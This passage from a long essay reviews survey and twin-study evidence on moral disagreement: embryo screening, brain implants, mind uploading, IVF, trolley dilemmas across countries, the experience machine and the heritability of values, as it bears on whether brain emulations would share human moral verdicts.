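Many of the participants had no settled view. For every moral statement about germline editing, the most common answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Opinions about embryo screening are similarly unsettled. Polygenic screening estimates an embryo's chances of developing a disease or trait by adding up the small effects of many genes, so that parents using IVF can choose which embryo to implant. American parents can already pay for it. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* reports that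 nearly three-quarters of American adults supported its use, but only about a third approved of using it for traits unrelated to disease. In a second survey, the researchers showed some people a list of possible drawbacks before asking for their opinion and showed it to others afterwards. Approval was 28 percentage points lower among those who saw the list first (Medical Xpress, 2024). Many of these people were still making up their minds, and a single poll can make their answers look like firm disagreement.

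*Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023) is more useful for separating facts from values, because the researchers told participants to assume some of the facts. They described three ways to raise a child's chance of getting into a leading American university from 3 to 5 per cent: an entrance exam preparation course, embryo screening and gene editing. For screening and editing, participants had to assume that they were already using IVF and that the service was safe. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, 58 per cent had no moral objection to screening and 41 per cent had none to editing.

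So people disagreed even when the researchers held the benefit and safety constant, and more of them objected to one method than to another that would achieve the same thing. A difference in values would produce that pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove there was one, because people don't always believe what a questionnaire tells them to assume. They may also have disagreed about facts the researchers didn't specify, such as whether only the rich could afford the service.

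People's stated views on embryo screening can also differ from what they would choose. In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues found that Americans were more willing to test embryos for heart disease than for low intelligence or antisocial behaviour. Another group saw genetic information about two embryos at a time and had to choose one. This group avoided embryos with a raised chance of low IQ or antisocial behaviour almost as often as those with a raised chance of heart disease, according to NUS Medicine's *Embryo screening choices reveal a gap between attitudes and actions* (2026). The researchers found a similar pattern among 623 people in China. This is evidence for the other side of the argument, since people in two very different societies treated an unfamiliar choice in much the same way. However, the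 choices were hypothetical, and the scenarios made the tests seem more accurate than real ones are.

Surveys of more countries also find considerable agreement when the purpose is clear. In 2020 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked people in 20 places about biotechnology. A median of 63 per cent called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, but a median of 69 per cent thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. The Center for Genetics and Society, in *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies*, calls this a "glaring contradiction" and blames the survey. The answers may conflict less than they appear to, because the first question gave no reason for the editing and the second described a sick baby. Religious people were less supportive than non-religious people, and Christianity Today (2020) reported that the gap was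 widest in the United States.

### Brain implants and longer lives

Americans are much warier of brain implants than of gene editing. In a November 2021 survey reported in the Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 56 per cent said that widespread use of implanted chips to speed up thinking would be bad for society, and only 13 per cent said it would be good. The other 31 per cent took no position. Most respondents (78 per cent) would not want a chip themselves.

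Some of these objections seem to be practical. More than half of respondents said they would find the chips more acceptable if people could switch the effects on and off, or if implanting them did not require surgery. Purpose mattered too, since 77 per cent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move. Someone who is worried about the surgery could agree with an enthusiast once a safer method exists.

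Another objection, that widespread use of the chips would be "meddling with nature", is harder to classify. Some 63 per cent said this, including 81 per cent of highly religious people and about half of the least religious. If highly religious people object because they believe God has set limits on what humans may do to themselves, their disagreement with an atheist depends on whether God exists and what God wants. By Brandt's definition it would not be fundamental, even though nobody expects to settle it soon. But belief in God is unlikely to explain most of the least religious people's answers, and they may well object to the alteration itself.

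Opinion on living longer was more evenly spread. When Pew asked about slowing ageing so that the average person would live decades longer, 41 per cent were excited, 29 per cent were concerned and about 30 per cent were equally excited and concerned. Highly religious people were again less enthusiastic.

### Uploading a mind

Mind uploading is the proposal closest to brain emulation. The Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues have studied what people think of it by asking them whether a scientist in a short story behaved morally. The scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy his brain to a computer. When they finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer.

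*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies, with 952 participants in all, in which people judged a story about a scientist who uploads his mind. People condemned the scientist more if they valued purity, measured with statements about things like chastity and decency, or if sexual matters easily disgusted them. Science fiction fans and people who feared death approved more. So did people who condemned suicide, which suggests that many of them did not think the scientist had killed himself. In some versions of the story the mind went into an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and in some the body survived. The researchers concluded that these details did not explain the results.

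Beliefs about death matter too. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) asked 1,007 people to judge the same kind of story on a 7-point scale. The scientist's average rating was 4.58 among people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. This part of the disagreement seems to be about facts, like the dispute over killing elderly parents in Brandt's imagined society.

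Beliefs about death explain only a small part of the disagreement, however. The three averages are all close to the middle of the scale, so people with the same belief must often have disagreed with one another. Among people who shared a belief about the afterlife, those who felt more strongly that their own life mattered approved of uploading less, but this feeling accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in approval (the correlation was −0.19). Religion's influence also seems to depend on where people live. In earlier research by the same group, religious Americans approved of uploading less than other Americans did, but the researchers found no such difference in Finland.

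Nobody knows why sexual disgust predicts people's views on mind uploading. In *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo told PsyPost that his group had repeated the result "over and over again" and could not explain it. The role of purity is also uncertain. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reviews evidence that disgust is not specific to purity violations and that anger may matter more. If people condemn uploading because of a feeling that has nothing to do with uploading, a defender of convergence can fairly call their verdict an error that reflection would correct, though some of those people might reply that the feeling is their reason for condemning it.

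People high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, also approved of uploading more in *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021). People who approve of uploading in a story may not volunteer for it themselves, but if they are more likely to, the first people to become emulations would be a skewed sample of human values.

### Disputes that fade and disputes that last

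People sometimes stop arguing about a technology. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* gives the example of eyeglasses, which some people once thought were the work of the devil. In vitro fertilization (IVF) is a better test because pollsters were asking about it almost from the start. In 1978, a month after the birth of the first IVF baby, over 60 per cent of people in one poll supported it. In the 2023 survey about university admissions, 78 per cent called IVF morally acceptable or not a moral issue, and only 6 per cent called it wrong, according to figures quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site. The two polls asked different questions, so the exact change is unknown, but the minority who objected has probably shrunk a good deal.

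Part of the reason may be that some worries about IVF were predictions that could be checked once children were born, such as the fear that they would be unhealthy. Other people may have got used to the idea, although familiarity does not always make people more favourable. In Pew's 2021 survey, Americans who knew a lot about the algorithms that social media companies use to detect false information were more likely to call them a bad idea than a good one, while people who knew less leaned the other way.

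Americans have not yet come to accept enhancement as they have IVF. In Pew Research Center surveys, 50 per cent said in 2016 that they would not want gene editing to protect their own baby from disease, and 49 per cent said the same in 2021. The share who would refuse a brain implant rose from 66 to 78 per cent. The religious divide also persisted. In 2016, 64 per cent of highly religious Americans thought that editing babies' genes would cross a line, compared with 28 per cent of the least religious, as Bryan County News reported in *How religious commitment affects people's reactions to medical advancements*. By 2021 the figure for the highly religious was 72 per cent. Pew described the technologies slightly differently in the two surveys, so the small changes may mean nothing. Five years is also a short time for attitudes to change, and IVF has been in use for more than forty.

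The dispute over the moral status of embryos has lasted throughout those forty years. *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (Funk and Hefferon, 2018) found that 72 per cent of Americans thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would have at birth, but that people's views also depended on whether the research would use human embryos. In November 2025, *4 In 5 Americans Are ‘Concerned’ About Silicon Valley’s Unregulated Embryo-Screening Scheme*, an article in The Federalist, still objected that IVF destroys embryos on a large scale. The Federalist is a partisan conservative magazine, so the article is evidence that the objection survives, but not that it is common. The article also argued that polls exaggerate support for IVF because many people do not know that it destroys embryos. If so, some of the present agreement about IVF rests on ignorance, and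 better information could revive the dispute.

The birth of healthy children through IVF does not settle whether a clinic may discard the embryos it did not implant. Two people can agree that an embryo a few days old has no nervous system and might become a child if implanted, and still disagree about whether to discard it. Some disagree because one of them believes the embryo has a soul, which is a difference about facts. Others may be like Yudkowsky's Bob, whose condemnation of abortion depended on a religious influence he had rejected. But if neither person believes in souls or makes Bob's mistake, it is hard to identify a fact that either is missing, so among disagreements about technology, this one has the best claim to be fundamental.

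The dispute over laboratory embryos comes closest to a case in which people agree about the old cases but disagree about the new one. Both sides think it is wrong to kill a child and harmless to throw away a skin sample, and an embryo in a dish resembles each in some ways. But the question was not completely new even in 1978, when the first IVF baby was born, because people had long been arguing about abortion.

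## Disagreement over unfamiliar moral dilemmas

Researchers can get a cleaner test of how people extend their values by inventing a case nobody has encountered and stipulating the facts.

### Choosing whom a car should kill

In one made-up case, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw pairs of outcomes like this and had to choose one from each. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these choices, made by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

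The program varied nine features of the accidents, including the number of people in each group, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because it mixed the features largely at random, the researchers could estimate the influence of each one separately. For age, they calculated

P(spared | young) − P(spared | old),

the difference between young and old characters' chances of survival, averaged over everything else. It was 0.49. One group always lived and the other always died, so visitors must have spared the young about 75 per cent of the time when an accident set young against old. The other strong preferences were for sparing humans rather than pets, and more lives rather than fewer.

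These preferences were widely shared. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Nationality affected how strong the preferences were. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries by their visitors' choices into a mainly Western group, an Eastern group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern group made up largely of Latin America and places with French influence. Visitors from the Eastern group had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those from the Southern group cared less about sparing humans rather than pets, and more about sparing women. People from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers. The size of the differences between the three groups is hard to judge, because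 the comparison used standardized scores, which would be the same if every gap were ten times smaller.

Anyone who found the website could take part, so the visitors may not have been typical of their countries. The results do agree with other evidence, which is somewhat reassuring. The more a country differed culturally from the United States in an international survey of values, the more its visitors' choices tended to differ from Americans' (correlation 0.49).

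The forced choice is a more serious problem for studying disagreement. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving decided in 2017 that a car should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. A visitor who agreed with the commission could not say so and still had to choose which group to kill. An average near zero could therefore mean that nobody cared about a feature, or that people had strong, opposing preferences about it. There were also about 26 million possible accidents, so two visitors rarely judged the same one.

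### The same three trolleys in 42 countries

On another part of the website, everyone saw the same three versions of the trolley problem, which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a man can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because the one person's body stops it. In Footbridge, the man can stop the trolley by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path.

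Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. In every country, people approved of the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge, with national approval rates averaging 81, 72 and 51 per cent. The participants were far from representative of humanity. Among those who gave details about themselves, about three-quarters were men and about three-quarters were under 32.

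A second large study examined what makes Footbridge seem worse. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries and asked them to rate each sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Having to use physical force to kill the victim, such as a push, lowered the average rating by 0.85 points in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern ones and 0.59 in Western ones. Earlier American research had found that physical force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. The replication found strong evidence for this in the West but inconclusive evidence in the East and South. Only 323 Eastern participants remained in that test, far fewer than the planned 1,800, so the effect may also exist in the East.

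The numbers fell so low because the main analysis excluded 80.6 per cent of participants, some for failing attention checks or finding the questions confusing. More than half of all participants already knew about such dilemmas, so even the trolley problem is no longer entirely unfamiliar. Bago and colleagues still found the effect of physical force when they included everyone. According to a later review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, people in all 45 countries also found the sacrifice more acceptable in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

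Neither project reached many people who live without the internet, but smaller studies have. The same review describes one in which indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for several, but *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming population in Nicaragua. Living in a small rural society evidently doesn't shift everyone's answers in the same direction.

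### How much approval varies

The share of people who approve of a particular sacrifice varies much more between countries than how people rank the cases. Ahlenius and Tännsjö found in 2012 that 81 per cent of Americans and 52 per cent of Chinese participants would divert the trolley in Switch, while 39 per cent of Americans and 22 per cent of Chinese participants would push in Footbridge. Awad and colleagues also found Americans more willing than Chinese people to sacrifice someone, but they warn against treating this as the typical difference between West and East, because Americans are among the most willing Westerners and Chinese people among the least willing Asians. Other national differences have been less consistent across studies. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* found Russians less willing than Westerners in all three cases, but a larger study found no difference between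 Russians and Americans.

People from the same country also disagree a great deal. Based on the 2012 figures for Switch, an American and a Chinese participant picked at random would disagree 49 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two Chinese participants and 31 per cent for two Americans. Cultural differences therefore can't fully explain the disagreement.

Some of the difference between countries may come from worry about what others will think. In the 42-country study, people approved of sacrifice less in countries where they find it hard to replace their friends (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across the three cases). People who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, and a bad impression does more harm in those countries. This could lead people to hide their opinions, though Awad and colleagues think it could also change what they believe.

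A newer experiment fits this explanation. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how likely they were to act, and how many people out of 100 would find acting acceptable. The two groups gave similar estimates of what other people would accept, but the Chinese participants were less willing to act themselves. This difference was clear in the switch case but not detectable in the footbridge case. Jiang and Harvey speculate that the Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove. However, the groups also differed in average age (40 for the English, 27 for the Chinese). When all the questions were combined, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

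Opinion within a population also changes too quickly for a change in brain architecture to explain it. Research that Awad and colleagues cite found that acceptance of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge has risen steadily for decades, reaching 45 to 60 per cent among people born after 1990.

### Sharing an order without sharing a verdict

People can rank the cases identically and still disagree about what to do. Suppose each case j has a degree of repugnance r(j), which is the same for everyone, and each person i has a limit t(i). The person approves of the sacrifice if

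t(i) ≥ r(j).

If everyone found Switch the least repugnant case, Loop the next and Footbridge the most, anyone who would push the large person would also divert the wagon in the other two cases. In a country with this shared ranking and the international average acceptance rates, 19 per cent of people would reject all three sacrifices, 9 per cent would accept only Switch, 21 per cent would accept Switch and Loop, and 51 per cent would accept all three. Two people picked at random would disagree about at least one case 65 per cent of the time, despite ranking the cases in the same way. Real people are presumably less orderly, but the example shows that a common ranking does little to prevent disagreement.

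The common ranking is evidence for a shared design. The 42 countries have different laws, religions and languages, and few parents anywhere teach their children how to judge cases like Loop. Awad and colleagues therefore attribute the ranking to basic processes of thought. Jiang and Harvey object that Awad and colleagues offer no evidence for this. Another possible explanation is that, as with other moral universals, the demands of living together teach people everywhere that it is especially bad to use physical force on someone. That could explain the reluctance to push, but not why people prefer Switch to Loop, since the man only flips a switch in both. The preference for Switch over Loop also appears to be about equally strong around the world, while the difference between Loop and Footbridge varies from country to country. The preference for Switch over Loop is therefore the best evidence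 for a shared design, though the difference is only about nine percentage points.

The varying levels of approval support the argument from disagreement, because the safety claim is about what a mind will do in a new case. Whether someone pushes the large person depends on their limit as well as their ranking, and the limit varies between countries, neighbours and generations with the same brain architecture. A defender of the safety claim could still hope that the shared ranking keeps an emulation's verdicts within bounds. The ranking would probably rule out a mind that pushed the large person but refused to flip the switch, but it would still allow either of the answers that people most often disagree about.

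### A moral grammar with adjustable settings

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser have defended a theory that could explain both the common ranking and the varying verdicts. They compare morality to language. Many linguists think all human languages share an inborn design with a few open settings, such as whether a verb comes before or after its object, and that children fix these settings by listening to the people around them. In Mikhail and Hauser's theory, everyone unconsciously breaks an act down into its causes, intentions and effects, then applies a set of rules to classify it as permissible or impermissible. Pushing someone off a bridge breaks a rule against battery, whereas the death in Switch is a side effect of diverting the wagon. Experience would set other matters, such as whose lives deserve most protection.

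Jiang and Harvey's experiment gives the theory a little support. If the rules prohibit battery as well as killing, people should judge the cases in much the same way when the victims would be injured instead of killed. In some versions, the wagon would cause severe injuries with no lasting effects, and Jiang and Harvey found no sign that this changed people's judgments in either country. However, samples of 94 may have been too small to reveal an effect.

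The main objection is that children could learn the same rules without an inborn grammar. Linguists infer an inborn design because children master rules that nobody teaches them and that they could hardly work out from the speech they hear. Moral teaching is much more explicit, since adults tell children not to hit, punish them when they do, and ask whether they meant it. A child who dislikes seeing people hurt and is good at learning rules might need nothing more. Mikhail and Hauser's side can reply that nobody teaches children to distinguish Switch from Loop, and that many adults who draw the distinction struggle to explain it. Studies of young children would help settle the matter, but there are very few, according to *Early ethics*, a 2026 study of preschoolers.

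The comparison with language also has difficulty explaining disagreement within a community. People who grow up in the same village usually acquire nearly the same grammar, but the Footbridge dilemma divides people almost evenly in the average country. Defenders of moral grammar can reply that factors outside the grammar also affect verdicts, just as tiredness causes mistakes in speech. But the more disagreement these factors explain, the less the grammar determines people's verdicts. Defenders also need to list the grammar's possible settings in advance. Most people think an accidental wrong is less bad than an intentional one, but people in some small-scale societies judge the two alike. If defenders can add a setting for every such discovery, no pattern of disagreement could count against the theory.

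Even if Mikhail and Hauser are right, their theory offers little support for the safety claim. Japanese and English speakers can't understand one another, despite whatever design all languages share. Similarly, an emulation with only the common moral design would lack the settings that make one person's verdicts differ from another's.

### A life of simulated happiness

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick invented a case about what people want for themselves, whereas trolley problems are about what people may do to others. A machine can give you any experience you like, such as that of writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In a later version, you forget that you ever entered the machine, so everything seems real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter the machine. Many philosophers took this as decisive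 evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes.

Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students preferred reality. But many may have been answering a slightly different question. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that broke the rules of the case, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Some said that other people depended on them, although Nozick had asked readers to ignore this. Philosophers were no better at accepting the rules in a study by Guido Löhr. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* notes that some participants who refused the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter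 it permanently.

People may also refuse because they want to keep the life they have. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He told students that they had been living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told some that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and others that they were rich artists in Monaco.

The reversed case has a bias of its own, because the machine is now the familiar life. Weijers tried to remove the bias by inventing a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences took place in the machine. Participants had to say which life would be better for Boris from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's choice still mixes two questions, since the machine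 offers him more pleasure as well as less reality. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. The share of people choosing the machine depended heavily on the version:

| Version of the choice | Researcher | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's case | Weijers | 16% |
| Already in the machine, jail outside | De Brigard | 87% |
| Already in the machine, wealth outside | De Brigard | 50% |
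| Boris, happier in the machine | Weijers | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland | 10% |

In the jail version, only 13 per cent of participants chose reality when asked to imagine they were already in the machine, but leaving would have put them in a prison cell. Their choice may therefore reflect a wish to avoid prison, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a sign of attachment to the status quo. The Monaco version is a better test, and half of its participants still chose to stay in the machine. But De Brigard's groups were small, with no more than about 24 students in each.

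### Wording and attachment to the life one has

The difference between Nozick's case and the first Boris case is about 40 percentage points. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralizing the status quo. By this estimate, attachment to the status quo accounts for less than a third of the difference. That share may be too high, because the version designed to neutralize the status quo also mentions that Boris's real life has been the less enjoyable half, which is a reason to choose the machine. De Brigard still favours an explanation based on bias, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

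Attachment to one's present life is not always a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people who refuse to leave a familiar life may simply not want to lose their friends and home. Weijers later tested a related idea with a new version of Nozick's case, in which 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought entering the machine would be best for them. When the story added that their family and friends had all entered separate machines, 68 per cent of another 101 thought so. In both versions, anyone who entered would meet only simulated people. Many of those who prefer reality therefore seem to want to be with the real people in it, and they could keep that value after reflection.

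Better wording did not reduce disagreement. Two randomly chosen participants would disagree about 27 per cent of the time in Nozick's original case, and about 50 per cent of the time in the first Boris case, which Weijers designed to remove bias. These percentages come from small samples of students, and a person might not give the same answer twice. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who expects disagreement to shrink as errors disappear, because errors may have produced much of the agreement in the original case.

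Participants agreed most when choosing reality meant giving up no pleasure. In Rowland's version, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. The questionnaire had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 gave that as their explanation. Most people apparently think reality has some value, but they divide almost evenly when choosing it means giving up a great deal of pleasure. The trolley cases are similar. Most people agree that pushing someone is worse than flipping a switch, but they divide almost evenly over whether to push.

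## Genes, family and culture as sources of moral difference

Answers to trolley dilemmas run in families to some extent. *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers* reports that mothers and their own children gave matching answers 71 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for mothers and children paired at random. A mother could have passed on her view through her genes or through the way she talks about right and wrong, and the resemblance alone doesn't show which. If people disagree mainly because of their upbringing, then upbringing can change values a lot even among people who share a brain architecture. But if the disagreement is mainly genetic, people may not share an architecture as fully as the argument from disagreement assumes.

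### How twin studies separate genes from upbringing

Identical twins come from one fertilized egg and share nearly all their genes. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, the extra resemblance probably comes from genes.

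The method divides the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. Heritability, A, is the share associated with genetic differences. Shared environment, C, is the share due to whatever makes siblings who grow up together more alike, such as their parents and neighbourhood. Non-shared environment, E, covers everything else that makes them differ, including errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C, so their correlations should be

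rMZ = A + C and rDZ = A/2 + C,

where MZ stands for monozygotic (identical) and DZ for dizygotic (fraternal). Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves A/2, and the rest follows:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
C = 2rDZ − rMZ
E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose researchers ask twins how important honesty is to them, and the answers correlate at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then twice the difference between the two correlations, or 40 per cent. Shared environment is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical correlation, or 5 per cent, and the remaining 55 per cent is non-shared environment.

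The most disputed assumption behind these formulas is that parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in any way that affects the trait. If more similar treatment added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation in the example, the true heritability would be 30 per cent instead of 40.

The formulas also assume that people don't choose partners who resemble them in the trait being studied, but they often do. A meta-analysis cited in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. When parents are alike in this way, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas count some of that genetic resemblance as shared environment.

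A third assumption is that the effects of genes add together. If genes work in combination, fraternal twins can be less than half as alike as identical twins, and the formula for C may give a negative number.

Finally, the method assumes that genes and surroundings vary independently. Suppose a child with an inborn taste for risk seeks out reckless friends, who make the child even bolder. The formulas count the friends' influence as genetic, because an identical twin would probably choose similar friends.

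Adding parents, other siblings or adopted children to the study makes some of these problems easier to handle, but the results still depend on the model. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, an essay on the history of these models, points out that cultural transmission from parent to child can produce the same pattern of family resemblance as genes. When it does, researchers need data on separated families, such as adoptive ones, to distinguish the two.

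Small samples add considerable uncertainty. With about 135 pairs of each kind, the 40 per cent in the example would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 80 per cent. Even with 1,000 of each, the margin would be about 15 percentage points either way.

### Values in children and adults

Most twin research on values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, which includes benevolence, power, security and self-direction. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most studies and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. This range excludes non-significant estimates, many of which were presumably lower. Shared environment generally had a weaker effect than genes, while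 non-shared environment contributed to every value.

One of the more informative studies also included the twins' parents. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, asked 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 how much they resembled people in short descriptions, such as someone who likes to be in charge and tell others what to do. Their parents answered the same questions. Averaged over eight values, the differences between the children divided up as follows:

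| Source of differences | As measured | Corrected for unreliable scales |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 26% | 37% |
| Parents' influence through the environment | 1% | 1% |
| Parents' genes and the home they provide, acting together | 1% | 2% |
| Other surroundings that twins share | 7% | 10% |
| Non-shared environment | 65% | 50% |

Parents who valued benevolence or achievement tended to have children who did too, but the correlations were weak, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, and shared genes accounted for nearly all of the resemblance. The environment twins shared apart from their parents, perhaps mainly their friends, had more effect than the parents did.

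The estimates for individual values varied widely around the averages. Genes accounted for 47 per cent of the differences in how much children valued achievement and none of the differences in how much they valued security. The simple formulas are also rough. For achievement, the raw correlations were 0.49 for identical twins and 0.04 for fraternal twins of the same sex, which would make heritability 90 per cent and shared environment minus 41 per cent. Kandler and colleagues avoided such impossible results by fitting a model to the whole family and allowing for genes that act in combination.

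*Values in Middle Childhood*, by Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, found a similar mixture in a smaller sample of younger children, 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. Genes accounted for 29 to 47 per cent of the differences in three broad groups of values, but the study found no genetic contribution to openness to change. The German study found a genetic contribution of 41 per cent for openness to change, so estimates for particular values are not very stable.

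### A dispute over short questionnaires

Moral views have been harder to study than general values. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgment to inborn concerns with harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. If these concerns are inborn and people differ in how strongly they feel them, the differences should be partly heritable. Smith, Alford and colleagues tested this with Australian twins in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017). They found little evidence that the foundations were heritable, and people's scores changed considerably over about two years.

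Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, replied that the researchers had hardly measured the foundations. Their first survey used only two questions per foundation, and Haidt's group had dropped three of the ten questions from its own questionnaire because they worked badly. Haidt checked the same ten questions in an older set of answers from 28,596 people. The average reliability of the two-question scales, judged by how well answers to related questions agree, was 0.53. It was 0.71 for the four-question scales in the twins' second survey and 0.74 for the six-question scales that Haidt recommends.

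Unreliable scales lower estimates of heritability. Random error makes both identical and fraternal twins seem less alike, so the measured heritability is roughly the true heritability multiplied by the scale's reliability. A foundation that was 40 per cent heritable would appear 30 per cent heritable on Haidt's preferred scale and only 21 per cent heritable on the two-question scale. In a modest sample, 21 per cent is hard to distinguish from zero.

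Smith and Hatemi reanalysed the data for *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020), making choices meant to inflate the heritability. Their highest estimates were 12 to 14 per cent with the ten-question version and 23 to 24 per cent with the twenty-question version. Even then, models with no genetic influence fitted the data just as well. Dividing their estimates by Haidt's reliabilities gives about 24 and 33 per cent. This correction is rough, because Smith and Hatemi had discarded some of the questions, but it suggests that poor measurement explains part of the result.

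Later evidence favours Haidt's view. Zakharin and Bates (2022) ran two twin studies with a total of 2,020 people. In the first, they found significant heritability for two broad factors, one covering concern for individuals and the other concern for what binds groups together. So moral foundations are probably heritable to some degree, even though the earlier test could not detect this.

A rival theory treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and data from twins also give it some support. Health & Medicine Week (2024) summarized a preprint that tested for seven kinds of morality: family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. The researchers concluded that several heritable mechanisms influence moral values, and models with fewer than seven factors fitted poorly. The researchers also had to include a general factor covering all seven,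 which was not significantly heritable and may just reflect a tendency to agree with any questionnaire item.

### Twins and trolley problems

Questionnaires about loyalty or fairness mostly cover familiar situations. Sacrificial dilemmas come closer to testing how people extrapolate their values, because few people have had to decide whether to kill one person to save five. Smith and Hatemi found "consistent and significant evidence of heritability" in twins' answers to such dilemmas, although their data had shown little evidence that moral foundations are heritable.

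The psychologist Timothy Bates also found evidence that genes influence moral attitudes. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, Bates gave a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes to 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Willingness to harm someone for a greater good was 42 per cent heritable, and commitment to everyone's welfare without favouritism was 58 per cent heritable. Largely different genes seemed to influence the two attitudes. Growing up in the same home made little difference to either.

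The woman and her brother, who wants to send letters in their dead father's voice, share about half of the genes that vary between people, and they grew up in the same home. These results suggest that the home did little to make their moral views alike. But a questionnaire about harm and welfare measures how strongly people hold a principle, not how they extend it to a new case.

### Authority, hierarchy and political change

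The family home has a larger effect on some political attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, convention and collective security, and social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. Kandler and colleagues reviewed earlier twin studies, which attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the differences in authoritarianism to genes and 10 to 30 per cent to surroundings that twins share. For social dominance, the averages were about 30 per cent for genes and 10 per cent for shared surroundings.

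A study of 1,440 German families, with twins aged about 15, 21 and 27, found that parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through the home as well as through their genes. Parents also tended to provide homes that reinforced whatever leaning their children had inherited. Neither effect of the home was noticeable for social dominance. According to Petrova (2026), in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, the researchers suggest that obedience and tradition are part of running a household, while rivalry between groups mostly takes place outside it.

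The researchers expected genes to account for more of the differences among the older twins, who can choose their own friends and news, but found no significant change. Influences that only twins share had a larger effect on authoritarianism in adulthood than at 15. Each scale had only four questions. The study also compared different twins at each age, so the results may reflect when the twins grew up rather than how old they were.

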